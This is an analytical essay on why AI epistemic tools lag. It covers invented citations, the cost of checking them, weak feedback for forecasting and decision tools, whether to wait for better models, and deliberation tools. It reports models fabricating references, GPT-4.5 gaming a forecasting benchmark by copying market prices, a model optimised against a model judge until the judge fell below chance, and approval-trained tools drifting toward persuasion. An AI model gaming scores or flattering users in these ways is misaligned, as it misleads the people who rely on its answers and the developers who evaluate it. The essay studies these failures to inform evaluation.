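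Yin's sample includes preprints, papers posted online before peer review, which may explain part of the difference. Topaz's team also used a strict test, counting a reference as invented only if its title was missing from four databases. One was Google Scholar, which creates entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists. An invented reference that several papers repeat could therefore pass as real. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes a non-existent work with 43 citations on Google Scholar. Some invented references are older than language models, but both audits show a steep rise after researchers began to use the models widely.

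Newer models invent far fewer references. A 2023 study found that 55% of the references ChatGPT gave in short literature reviews were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented references, although some models still do. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets their results as showing that the best models' rate of fake references is at or near zero. He also notes that OpenScholar's claimed advantage in citations was over GPT-4o, which is now obsolete. Queen and Zou's analysis has not been peer reviewed, and it tests whether a reference exists, not whether it supports the claim.

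Journals' figures for invented references can keep rising while the models improve. Papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so those published in early 2026 mostly reflect the tools of 2025. Topaz also points to wider use of AI, including older models, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. If the new models continue to invent so few references, the number in journals should eventually fall, as it may already have begun to do in the courts.

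A model can add invented sources when it rewrites a draft, even if the writer collected real ones first. One psychologist told Retraction Watch that she had kept her sources in a reference manager, but that each round of refining the draft introduced invented ones. She said she then sent the journal the wrong draft.

### Consultants and reviewers of medical evidence

Clients pay consulting firms for results they can trust, so a false reference can damage a firm's reputation and cost it money. In 2025, Deloitte refunded part of its fee to the Australian government for a report that cited nonexistent works. Hale reported the same kind of failure at KPMG in June 2026 (*A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations*). Outsiders found these errors by reading the reports closely, so the cases can't show how common such errors are in reports that only the client sees.

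In medicine, an invented reference can enter the evidence behind a treatment. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the papers Topaz's team flagged included 79 systematic reviews and 28 studies of clinical trials. Publishers had corrected or retracted only 1.6% of the flagged papers, none of them because of the references.

In their position statement, Cochrane and its partners hold reviewers responsible for any use of AI, but allow them to use it if they can show that it doesn't compromise the rigour of the review. People must oversee the AI's work, and reviewers must disclose any AI that made or suggested a judgement. A team can therefore let software screen studies once the team has good evidence that the software is accurate. This is more flexible than the court rule that every citation must be correct.

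### When checking cancels the time saved

Suppose a literature review takes 10 hours by hand, and a tool drafts one in half an hour with 60 citations. The user then checks every citation:

Hours saved = 10 − 0.5 − 60 × (hours per check)

The 60 checks take 6 hours at 6 minutes each, so the user saves 3.5 hours. At 12 minutes each, they take 12 hours and the user loses 2.5 hours. The user breaks even at 9.5 minutes a check.

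Real checks can easily take that long. After the test of 13 models, the Chinese researchers searched published papers for invented references, and 16 people spent about a month rechecking 2,530 suspicious ones, or about 158 each. If each person spent an hour per working day on it, each reference took nearly 8 minutes, mostly to establish whether the work existed. These were hard cases, but deciding whether a long court opinion supports a claim can take longer.

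The calculation must also include the errors that remain. Suppose a missed error takes the user 5 hours on average to correct and apologize for, and a check catches 90% of errors. The table shows the hours saved compared with writing the review by hand.

| Share of citations with an error | Check all, 6 minutes each | Check all, 12 minutes each | Check none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (3 errors in 60) | 2.0 | −4.0 | −5.5 |
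| 1% (0.6 errors) | 3.2 | −2.8 | 6.5 |
| 0.1% (0.06 errors) | 3.5 | −2.5 | 9.2 |

Cutting a tool's errors to one fiftieth saves a user who checks everything only another hour and a half, because the user still has to do all 60 checks. Users gain much more if they can stop checking. With these figures, a 6-minute check is worthwhile if more than about 2.2% of citations contain an error. If a missed error is as bad as losing 100 hours, which it might be for a lawyer who loses a client over it, the threshold falls to about 0.1%.

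This helps to explain why a tool can improve for years without becoming much more useful to a profession. The time saved rises slowly while people check everything, then jumps once errors are rare enough that they can stop checking. Current tools still make far too many unsupported claims for that. At an error rate of 30%, close to Claude's result with search on HalluHard, the draft would contain 18 errors. A careful checker would still miss about two of them, and the user would do better to write the review by hand.

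The assumption that people catch 90% of errors may be too optimistic. The same Chinese team surveyed 94 researchers, and 87% of those who used AI said they always verified its output. But 41.5% of respondents copied bibliography entries without checking them, and 17.3% had cited AI-recommended papers without reading them.

When users skip the checks, some of the burden falls on other people. Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned in January 2026 that invented citations waste the time and money of the court and the opposing party. In science, editors and reviewers have to catch the errors. One journal editor rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January because of false references, according to El Comercio's *Miles de publicaciones científicas podrían contener citas inventadas por inteligencia artificial*.

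### Which remedies make checking cheaper?

Showing the supporting passage beside each claim is the most direct way to reduce checking time, because the reader compares two short texts instead of searching a long document. If this cut a 12-minute check to 3 minutes, the user in the example would save 6.5 hours instead of losing 2.5. Software has to copy the passage from the source, because models invent quotations too. The reader also needs a link to the surrounding text, since a judge may describe an argument only to reject it.

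Automatic link checks are simple to build and remove most dead links. Rao and colleagues wrote one in 83 lines of code and let three models use it to correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from between 5% and 16% to under 1%. A smaller model kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, so the method needs a model that can act on the results. Paywalls and sites that block automated visitors left up to a fifth of the links unclassified. For court decisions, the Free Law Project, where Hicks works, offers free tools that compare citations with real court records. These checks only show whether a source exists, so the user still has to check whether it supports the claim.

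A second model can attempt that too. If it flagged 10 of the 60 citations, including 90% of the errors, the user could check just those 10, in one hour instead of six. The user would catch 90% of the errors among them, or 81% of the total, and so miss 19% of all errors instead of 10%. With three errors in the draft, the user would lose about 1.4 hours on average to the extra misses, far less than the five hours saved. But if nobody knows how often the second model is wrong, the user has to check its verdicts too, which removes the saving. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) offers a way to measure that error rate, using 624 pairs of claims and citations, some with deliberate faults such as a plausible page that doesn't support the claim. Asking the model that wrote a draft to correct it, as the Louisiana lawyer did, gives the user no measured error rate to rely on.

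Sampling reduces the number of checks but not the time each one takes. A user who checks 20 of a draft's 60 citations spends 2 hours instead of 6. If three citations are wrong, a random sample of 20 misses all three 29% of the time. Sampling is therefore a good way to reject a bad draft and may be enough for an internal memo, but it is unsuitable for a court filing, where one invented case can bring a fine.

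An audited error rate would let a tool's users share the work of checking it. An independent body would test the tool on a known kind of task, and users could then decide whether its errors are rare enough to stop checking every item. The audit would need frequent repetition, because Queen and Zou found that 44% of 50 published findings about language models had largely ceased to hold by September 2026. It would also have to cover each field separately, because error rates can differ widely between them. In Rao and colleagues' test, 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine. Even a good audit saves little time in a profession whose rules still require a person to verify every citation. Certification rules like the new court rule protect judges and opponents by returning the work of checking to the person who files the document, but they don't make that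 work faster.

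## Which tools are held back by missing data and feedback?

When developers change a prompt or train a model further, they need to know whether the tool's answers got better. For many epistemic tasks, they can't find out quickly or cheaply. Coding has plenty of ground truth, meaning independent answers for scoring a tool's output, and short-range forecasting has a fair amount. Advice on decisions has very little, which is a large part of why decision support lags behind.

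### Why coding agents improved so quickly

A programmer can write a test that runs code and compares the result with the right answer. A test for a sorting program might give it the list 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3. Running the test takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* cites this access to ground truth as part of the reason coding agents are so good.

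Developers can use the same tests to train the model and to improve the product around it. In training, the model attempts a problem many times, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that passed. To improve the product, developers change the scaffold, rerun the tests and keep the change if more of them pass. A coding agent can also run tests while it works and correct its own mistakes.

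Known answers also speed up work on other tools. In a project meant to last 24 hours, Hugging Face's engineers could find a 22-point difference between two versions of their research agent because GAIA's questions have answers that software can check. Most epistemic tasks have fewer known answers to check against.

| Task | What shows whether the output is good | When it arrives | Usual substitute | How the substitute fails |
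|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range forecasts | The event | Days to months | Past questions | Outcomes leak |
| Cited research reports | The sources, for single claims only | Minutes per claim | Expert rubrics, model judges | Reports learn to suit the judge |
| Long-range forecasts | The event | Years or decades | Simulations, old data series | Skill may not carry over |
| Advice on decisions | The result of the option taken, never of the others | Months to years | Simulations, user approval | Advice can please and be wrong |
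| Conceptual argument | No agreed standard | Often never | Readers' approval | Persuasive writing wins |

### Training forecasters on resolved questions

Forecasts can be checked against events without relying on anyone's opinion, but this takes much longer than testing code. The Forecasting Research Institute needs about 10 days to collect enough resolved questions for a preliminary ranking, and waits 50 days before it adds a system to its main leaderboard. A team that waited 50 days after every change could try about seven changes a year. The 10-day ranking covers only questions from data series. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that these questions suit AI because they have plentiful history and short feedback loops.

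Testing on past questions is faster, but a set of questions goes out of date because each new model has more recent training data, which may contain the answers. This problem is called leakage. *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents*, published by the forecasting company FutureSearch, used only models whose training data ended before October 2025, and could not evaluate Claude Opus 4.7 because of leakage. Forethought suggests training models on text with a strict cutoff date, so that developers could test their methods on many later events without leakage.

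Resolved questions can also serve as training data. Halawi and colleagues gained a little accuracy this way in 2024. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a training method that uses one resolved event to score the forecasts the model would have made on several earlier dates. This gets more training out of each event, but forecasts about the same event are right or wrong together, so the model learns less from ten of them than from forecasts about ten separate events.

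*Do Your Own Research* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to search and then forecast. The model uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, and it trained on about 2,100 forecasting questions, each used once. On 265 new questions, it beat every frontier model in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5 by a narrow margin, at about 5% of the running cost.

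The largest gains were in calibration and in how often the model submitted a forecast. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they rate at 70% happen about 70% of the time. The average gap between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions it answered rose from 79% to nearly 100%. Some of this looks like elicitation, which means drawing out an ability the model already had. A model that can forecast but often fails to submit an answer needs only light training to become much more useful. The lead over the frontier models came mostly from 104 questions on which the market price was between 30% and 70%. That is a small sample, and Anthropic has since released Opus 5, so the ranking matters less than the improvement over the untrained model.

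The reward has to suit the task. In mathematics and coding, developers often give a model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) found that this training makes calibration worse because it doesn't penalise guessing. If a model's best answer has a 40% chance of being correct, guessing scores 0.4 points on average and answering "I don't know" scores 0, so the model learns to guess and gets no reward for reporting its uncertainty.

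Their remedy has the model state its confidence and adds a reward based on the Brier score. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the squared error of the stated confidence is subtracted. A model that is right 40% of the time then averages 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.16 if it states 40% confidence, and 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 if it states 100%. In their experiments, this improved calibration and kept accuracy high. Without the added term, the reward that works for coding agents can damage a forecasting or research tool, because its users need to know how far to trust it.

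A model can also get a good score without forecasting well, even though forecasting has the best ground truth of any epistemic task. GPT-4.5 did this on ForecastBench by copying market prices. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports that it came first among the models on market questions, so a developer who looked only at the score would have picked it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, names measurement as a central limitation, partly because leaked answers can explain some of the reported gains.

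### When another model does the grading

Someone can check many of a research report's claims against sources, but this takes time, which makes professionals slow to rely on research tools. The report's overall judgement is harder to score. Developers often ask an expert to write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover, and have a model check each report against it. A rubric is easy to reuse, but a report gets no credit for an important finding that the expert didn't expect, and it can cover every point and still reach the wrong conclusion.

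A model can also judge the work directly. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) measured the effects of training another model against such a judge. One model proposed machine learning experiments, a second predicted how well each would turn out, and the predictions served as the first model's reward. The researchers also ran some of the experiments to compare the judge's preferences with real results.

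Early in training, the judge picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. Without corrections from real experiments, its accuracy later fell to 37%, worse than chance. By then, the model writing the proposals was being rewarded for ones the judge picked, often over others that worked better. When the researchers regularly updated the judge with real results, it still chose correctly 61% of the time. On one set of proposals from this corrected run, the original judge was right 46% of the time and the updated judge 61%.

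A judge that is accurate when a developer first tests it can therefore become misleading after a model has trained against it. A modest number of real results seems to prevent the worst of this decline. For research reports, the equivalent would be to have experts keep checking a sample of the tool's newest output, which is slow and expensive but much cheaper than having them grade everything.

### Long-range forecasts

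Long-range forecasts have clear answers, but the answers come too late to be useful. *ForecastBench* (2025) asks for forecasts up to 3,650 days ahead, so the answers to some questions from 2024 won't be known until 2034. When Astral Codex Ten tried FutureSearch's system on a project to end respiratory infections, the system gave a 7% chance that these infections would halve in the United States by 2040, and nobody can yet say whether that was a good forecast.

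Forecasting tools can get feedback sooner if they are tested on a simulated world. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. The game is stopped at turn 60, and models receive a written report on every civilisation and answer questions about later turns. The game then continues, so the forecasts can be scored immediately. Nine leading models had an average Brier score of 0.205 when forecasting 30 turns ahead. At 210 turns ahead, their average was 0.264, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

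In a companion study from the same institute, *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models for a range of possible values instead of a yes or no. The more capable models gave better ranges at 30 turns, where the correlation between general ability and accuracy was 0.67, but worse ones at 210 turns, where it was −0.42.

This happens because strong models recognise accelerating growth and extend it. They raise the top of their range steeply, so their forecasts are far too high if growth then collapses. Merrill and colleagues found the same reversal in records of 1,339 measles seasons in American states, where the correlation fell from 0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at twenty. The reversal did not appear in series that grew steadily, even when those also crashed. In one test on Brazilian inflation in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could end the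 crisis but still followed the trend, and its central forecasts were about seven million times too high.

A working forecasting tool might avoid some of these errors, since many of the tests gave the models only numbers and no search. Naming the country and date removed the problem for COVID-19, though not for hyperinflation. But the usual yes-or-no scoring made the same forecasts look better as models became more capable, so a developer who relied on it would have picked the wrong model. The Institute plans to add questions about ranges to ForecastBench in autumn 2026.

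### What would happen if we did X?

Every decision depends on a forecast of what would happen under each option, and Telling the Future suggests that using forecasts may now be harder than making them. Feedback on decisions is also worse than feedback on forecasts. If a city raises its bus fares, it learns what happened to passenger numbers after the rise but never what would have happened without it.

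A conditional forecast, written P(Y | X), gives the probability of Y given that X happens. A causal forecast, written P(Y | do(X)), gives the probability of Y if someone makes X happen. The two can differ greatly. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* reports that Claude Opus 5 put the chance of an AI disaster causing more than $1 billion in damage at 62% if a law to pause frontier AI training passed and 8% if it didn't.

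Opus 5 gave a higher probability of disaster if the safety law passed than if it didn't. It put the law's chance of passing at only 1.5%, and its forecast assumed that Congress would pass the law only after some great shock, which would also make a disaster more likely. This is quite reasonable as a conditional forecast, but a legislator who read the two probabilities as advice would wrongly conclude that the law itself was dangerous.

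The Forecasting Research Institute has tested the simpler, conditional kind for some time. ForecastBench originally included combination questions, which ask for the probabilities of all four combinations of two events. These contain a conditional forecast:

P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) ÷ P(X)

If a model gives a 12% chance that X and Y both happen and a 28% chance that X happens without Y, its forecasts imply a 40% chance of X and a 30% chance of Y given X. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), which introduced ForecastBench, found that models were significantly worse at combination questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Institute tested conditional questions again about a year ago, models still did significantly worse on them, apparently because they did not fully grasp the idea. Experts at the Institute expected gradual improvement and thought current models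 were still behind the best superforecasters, but would not guess how the models compared with an average intelligent person.

Causal forecasts are harder to test, but games make it easier because they can be replayed. In June 2026 Lee and colleagues copied saved Freeciv games, changed one thing in each copy and let it run on. They either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models' forecasts were closer to the result when the models were told about the change. The average gains were 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

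This is an easy test, because a model told that a treasury has just received 500 gold ought to predict the treasury's size better. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine, did badly in a separate test. Its Brier score was 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 with a meaningless "if" clause added, so the conditional wording did not hurt its forecasts. When the clause described a real change of government, the score worsened to 0.360, though some of that may be because the altered games were harder to predict. Lee and colleagues call these runs demonstrations, and the Institute is preparing a larger test.

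Decision support is therefore late for two reasons. Models may reason badly about the effects of an action, which is a capability gap that a better interface won't close. They may also answer a conditional question well when the user wanted a causal one, and a better scaffold can help with that. In its product, FutureSearch instructs the forecaster to imagine advising the person about to decide, and to forecast each option as a separate hypothetical. The company says this works when one person decides, supplies the context, acts soon and can't easily reverse the choice.

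Grants usually meet those conditions. Government policy often doesn't, because committees make it slowly and successors can undo it. FutureSearch's evidence also includes no test of whether the causal forecasts are accurate, only its forecaster's record on ordinary questions and its own reading of the model's reasoning. Another approach is to make many conditional forecasts that hold other factors fixed. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to forecast but manageable for software. Astral Codex Ten reports at least one company trying something similar, but no study of how well it works.

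### When nobody can check the answer

Conceptual work, such as clarifying what "fairness" should mean in a policy, has the weakest feedback signal. Forethought wrote in 2024 that it is easier to measure whether someone has been persuaded than whether they have been persuaded of something true. A tool trained on whether readers found its explanations satisfying could become very good at persuasion while its developers believed it was becoming wiser.

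Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* calls this danger epistemic misalignment. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. Developers might not notice the problem, because they would be judging the tool by the same approval it was optimised for. In the experiment with the model judge, researchers noticed the decline because they could run the proposals. In the measles study, a different scoring rule revealed the problem. Conceptual arguments have no such independent check, and a second AI used as a judge would itself need checking.

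Forethought also argues in *AI for AI for Epistemics* that most tools can become fairly useful before this limit matters, because they can rely on the generally sensible judgement of the underlying models, and that the problem becomes serious when developers try to make a tool excellent. This seems right for a tool that finds objections to an argument or lists considerations a committee has missed, since users can evaluate those suggestions themselves. The argument is less reassuring for a tool that recommends a choice, especially if its developer trains it heavily on user approval. The underlying models were also trained on human ratings, so relying on their judgement reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

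Missing ground truth doesn't do much to justify the absence of simple tools, but it is a good reason to expect delays for tools that people could safely defer to. Researchers could collect some of the missing data now by testing whether people answer factual questions better or worse after discussing the subject with an AI, or by recording expert discussions and following the resulting decisions. Because this work depends on people and real outcomes, it may not go much faster when AI systems do more of the development.

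## Why do builders wait for the next model?

A builder with a capable model, good data and willing users may still wait, because much of a scaffold makes up for things the current model does badly. If the next model does them well, the builder will have spent months on software that nobody needs. This has happened with coding agents on familiar tasks, where a program of about a hundred lines now does roughly as well as elaborate products. On less familiar tasks, and in forecasting, good scaffolds still outperform simpler ones.

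### The bitter lesson

The argument for waiting usually comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton describes how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but progress levelled off, and simpler methods that used far more computing power overtook those programs. He argues that researchers plan as if computing power were fixed, when much more of it becomes available in only slightly longer than a typical project takes. A builder who writes a scaffold for today's model can make the same mistake by planning as if the model won't improve.

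Sutton was writing about research methods, and a product has a different goal. He grants that built-in human knowledge always helps in the short term, which may be long enough for a product to pay for itself. He also says that search and learning keep improving with more computing power. A scaffold that sends ten agents to research a question is one way to use more of it. By Sutton's reasoning, a prompt that tells the model to consider base rates before it answers should lose its value sooner than the scaffold, because the prompt builds in a human idea of how to think.

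OpenAI's leaders have given start-ups similar advice. In a 2024 podcast interview, Sam Altman said that 95% of start-ups should count on models improving rapidly rather than assume they would stay as they were. Companies that built only on GPT-4's abilities would be "steamrolled" if GPT-5 was as big an advance as GPT-4 had been, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman explains why OpenAI might steamroll your AI startup*. Brad Lightcap suggested asking how a company would react to a model 100 times better. OpenAI gains when start-ups plan around its next model, but Lightcap's question is still useful. A much better model would remove the need for a product that corrects its arithmetic, but not for one that gives it access to a ministry's records.

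### Coding agents became simpler as models improved

In SWE-bench, a system tries to repair faults reported in real programs, and hidden tests check the repairs. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) found in *SWE-agent* that GPT-4 Turbo struggled with the command line that programmers use. They gave it a file viewer that showed 100 lines at a time, a search command that returned at most 50 results, and an editor that rejected changes with obvious errors. On a set of 300 problems, the model solved 18.0% with these tools, compared with 11.0% without them. When the viewer showed whole files instead, it solved only 12.7%, probably because the extra text distracted it.

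Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, argued that models of the time struggled when they had to choose 30 or 40 actions in a row. Their system had the model follow fixed steps instead. The model found the likely files, narrowed the search to particular lines, and wrote 40 possible repairs, and the system then ran tests to pick one. GPT-4o solved 32.0% of the 300 problems this way, at $0.70 each, compared with 18.3% at $2.53 each when it ran inside SWE-agent.

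Models soon got better at choosing their own actions. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems. With GPT-4o, Agentless led SWE-agent by 15.6 points. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an updated SWE-agent came within two points of Agentless, and another agent, OpenHands, scored higher than Agentless.

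In 2025 the SWE-agent team released mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code at its core and gives the model only a command line. *Nano SWE Agent*, the team's page on PyPI, says that a lot of the special tooling from 2024 "is not needed at all". The program solved 65% of the Verified problems that year and over 74% by May 2026, when *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0* (Lieret and Jimenez, 2026) recommended it as the default over the team's earlier agent. Unlike Agentless, which was simple because it left the model almost no decisions, mini-SWE-agent is simple because it leaves the model nearly all of them, and this only works with a better model.

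*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared bare and elaborate agents running the same models, and *SWE-Serve* (2026) made the same comparison with some of the newest models. The table combines their results with the older results.

| Model | Test | Bare agent | Elaborate agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | SWE-bench Lite | 11.0 | 18.0 (SWE-agent) | +7.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 52.8 | 66.4 (OpenHands) | +13.6 |
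| Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-bench Verified | 64.9 | 70.4 (OpenHands) | +5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 76.8 | 77.6 (OpenHands) | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-Serve | 75.5 | 73.6 (Codex) | −1.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | SWE-Serve | 75.5 | 69.8 (Claude Code) | −5.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | ProgramBench | 42.9 | 52.3 (Claude Code) | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ProgramBench | 45.1 | 52.8 (Claude Code) | +7.6 |

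Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A team that kept the bare agent and waited for the new model could score 64.9%, almost as much as OpenHands had scored with the old one. OpenHands's lead over the bare agent narrowed with the new model, partly because high scores leave less room for improvement. But OpenHands also removed a smaller share of the bare agent's failures, 16% compared with 29% with the older model.

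These are mostly leaderboard entries with different settings, and SWE-Serve has only 53 tasks, so small differences mean little. In a more controlled test on 300 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, Hu and colleagues found that the lead of an elaborate agent called OpenCode shrank from 6.0 points with an older Qwen model to 2.7 with the newest. The pattern was less regular for the DeepSeek models, where the weakest gained little from OpenCode, the middle ones more, and the strongest 0.6 points.

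An old scaffold can also limit how much a new model helps. On a set of scientific research tasks in *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), switching to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, raised the score by 11.5 points inside mini-SWE-agent, a bare agent, but by only 6.1 inside Claude Code. Mini-SWE-agent also produced the best overall result, 68.3%. A better model may help less when the scaffold leaves less for the model to do. GPT-5 did worse than o3 inside Bridgewater's forecasting system, possibly for a similar reason.

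### What general assistants took over

In 2024, eight commercial coding products did better than Agentless on the 300 problems, and the best solved 43%. Agentless scored about 7 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than on those problems, so the best product might have scored around 50% on Verified. A year later, anyone could download mini-SWE-agent for free and score 65%. This doesn't show that customers left, because the companies could switch to newer models too, but they could no longer charge for the lead they had in 2024.

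General assistants also added a basic feature of research tools, the cited overview of a subject. Perplexity and others had first offered it as a separate product, but soon even free users of general assistants had it. Elicit has since added a tool for systematic reviews, which few users of general assistants do.

### Where the specialised layer kept its lead

The last two rows of the table come from ProgramBench, in which a model must rebuild a whole program by studying how the original behaves. Elaborate agents kept a large advantage here, and in the Qwen and DeepSeek families only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode. A better model can therefore make a scaffold more useful if the task is hard enough.

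Hu and colleagues recovered about four fifths of Claude Code's advantage over mini-SWE-agent by adding a few parts to the simpler agent, including file tools and specialised helper agents. Helpers with jobs specific to the task, such as comparing the copy's behaviour with the original's, were useful, but those with general jobs, such as "architecture design", lowered the score. On one program, the bare agent ran 133 experiments on the original and its copy passed 25% of the tests. With the added parts, the agent ran 43 experiments and its copy passed 68%. The researchers limited each attempt to 300 steps and switched off the models' extended reasoning, so models without these limits might need less help.

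Forecasting is another counterexample, and one closer to epistemic tools, because the best bots on Metaculus kept their lead over the simple ones as models improved. Research agents also still depend on their scaffolds. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison by Starace in which changing the scaffold changed the same model's score on GAIA by up to 28 points.

Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained their models specifically on SWE-bench-style repairs because the industry follows those scores closely. If so, workarounds become unnecessary soonest on tasks with well-known, easy-to-run tests. Scaffolds for decision support should stay useful longer, because model developers have less feedback to train on, but builders will also find it harder to tell whether these scaffolds help.

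A scaffold can also be worth building without raising the score if it reduces the number of tokens a model uses. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the model Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task inside mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million inside an agent with more tools, but GLM-5.3's token use was about the same in every scaffold.

### Working out whether to build

Suppose a scaffold takes three months to build, costs $250,000, and earns $50,000 a month until ordinary models catch up. If the lead counts from the day work starts, then:

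Builder's profit = (lead in months − 3) × $50,000 − $250,000

With a nine-month lead, which is Metaculus' estimate for forecasting, the scaffold earns $300,000 and makes a $50,000 profit. With a six-month lead, it earns $150,000 and loses $100,000. The builder breaks even at eight months. A builder who thinks six and nine months are the only possibilities should start only if nine is at least twice as likely as six.

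Whether to wait therefore depends heavily on how fast models improve. In 2026 Altman told founders that the next six months might feel like the last two years of model progress, according to *Sam Altman*, from the newsletter The AI Corner. If models improved four times as fast, they would make nine months' progress in just over two months, before the builder had finished. If a builder believes this forecast, they should wait, though it comes from someone who sells the models.

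Building faster weakens the case for waiting. If the same work took one month instead of three, the scaffold would earn back exactly its $250,000 cost over a six-month lead.

### When the builder is right to wait and society loses

A builder earns only part of the value a tool creates. A better epidemic forecast helps people who never pay for it. Rivals can also copy a good method, which lowers the builder's income but spreads the benefit. Suppose the tool's total value, including the builder's share, is three times what the builder earns.

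| Lead | Builder earns | Builder's profit | Value to everyone | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | $300,000 | $50,000 | $900,000 | $650,000 |
| 6 months | $150,000 | −$100,000 | $450,000 | $200,000 |
| 4 months | $50,000 | −$200,000 | $150,000 | −$100,000 |

With a six-month lead, the builder is right to wait, but society loses $200,000 of net value. The builder's interests conflict with society's in this way for any lead between about 4.7 and 8 months. In the six-month case, a grant of slightly more than $100,000 would persuade the builder to go ahead. With a nine-month lead, the builder would go ahead anyway, so the same grant would achieve nothing. With a four-month lead, waiting is best for everyone.

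Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) also warns that grants may only displace work that the market would have done anyway. Forethought suggests choosing applications that the market rewards poorly, and argues that even a brief acceleration can be worth paying for if it comes at a crucial time.

The example assumes that the whole scaffold becomes worthless once models catch up. If the builder could instead reuse enough of it to adapt it to the new model in one month for $100,000, and this gave another six-month lead, the second round would earn $250,000. The $150,000 profit would more than cover the first round's loss. The decision can therefore depend on how much of the scaffold remains useful with a new model.

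### Which parts of a tool last?

The lifetimes in this table are rough estimates.

| Part | Effect of a better model | Likely life |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and workarounds | Makes many of them useless or harmful | One model generation |
| Search integrations | Replaces simple web search, but not access to closed sources | Months for the open web, years for closed sources |
| Evaluation sets | Makes the questions easier, and its training data may contain the answers | Years, with new questions |
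| Proprietary data | Gets more out of the data | As long as others lack them |
| User trust | Requires new tests before users can rely on the tool again | Years, unless a serious failure ends it |

Prompts are probably the least durable part of a scaffold. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, found suggestive evidence that a scaffold's structure carries over to new models better than the wording of its prompts.

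Evaluation sets last longer than scaffolds because builders can use them to test every new model. Builders have used the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified to test models from GPT-4o, which solved 23% of them inside SWE-agent, to GPT-5.5, which solved 83% inside mini-SWE-agent. The problems now do little to separate the best models, but they have outlasted the first scaffolds built for them. SWE-bench warns that, even on the same problems, results from the first and second versions of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable, because the second changed how models issue commands.

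Forethought also prefers good datasets to scaffolding written for a particular model. For an epistemic tool, the most useful dataset may be a record of real users' questions, their decisions and what happened. A team can start collecting this data with a weak model or none, and if it waits, it can't later recover advice that nobody recorded.

Some software also lasts because it helps the user. The survey of agent design argues that research agents need to track the source of each piece of evidence, because no test can confirm that a report is right. A lawyer who must check every citation will still need the supporting passage beside each claim after the model improves.

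A builder who expects a short lead can postpone the elaborate scaffold and work on the parts that will still be useful with the next model. For a ministry's forecasting tool, the team can collect past questions with known outcomes, arrange access to internal records, and give officials a simple version to use. When a new model comes out, the team can run it on the same questions with and without each part of the scaffold, and remove any part that no longer helps.

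## Why have AI deliberation tools been slow to reach institutions?

Deliberation tools help groups exchange views and find where they agree. One person can use a forecasting tool alone, but a public deliberation achieves little unless an institution acts on the result. By November 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had trained a language model to write statements that people with different views would endorse, so waiting for a better model explains little of the delay since then. Governments now use AI to sort public comments, but in the main cases up to September 2026 they remained free to ignore what the public said. The biggest obstacle is that few offices have a duty to use the results, and distrust of AI makes such a duty harder to create.

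### How the Habermas Machine works

DeepMind's Habermas Machine is probably the most thoroughly tested of these tools. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher of public debate. It works with groups of about five people and takes about 15 minutes per question:

1. **Opinions.** Each person privately answers a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, in about 65 words.
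2. **Drafting.** A language model reads all the opinions and writes a set of possible group statements, for example 32.
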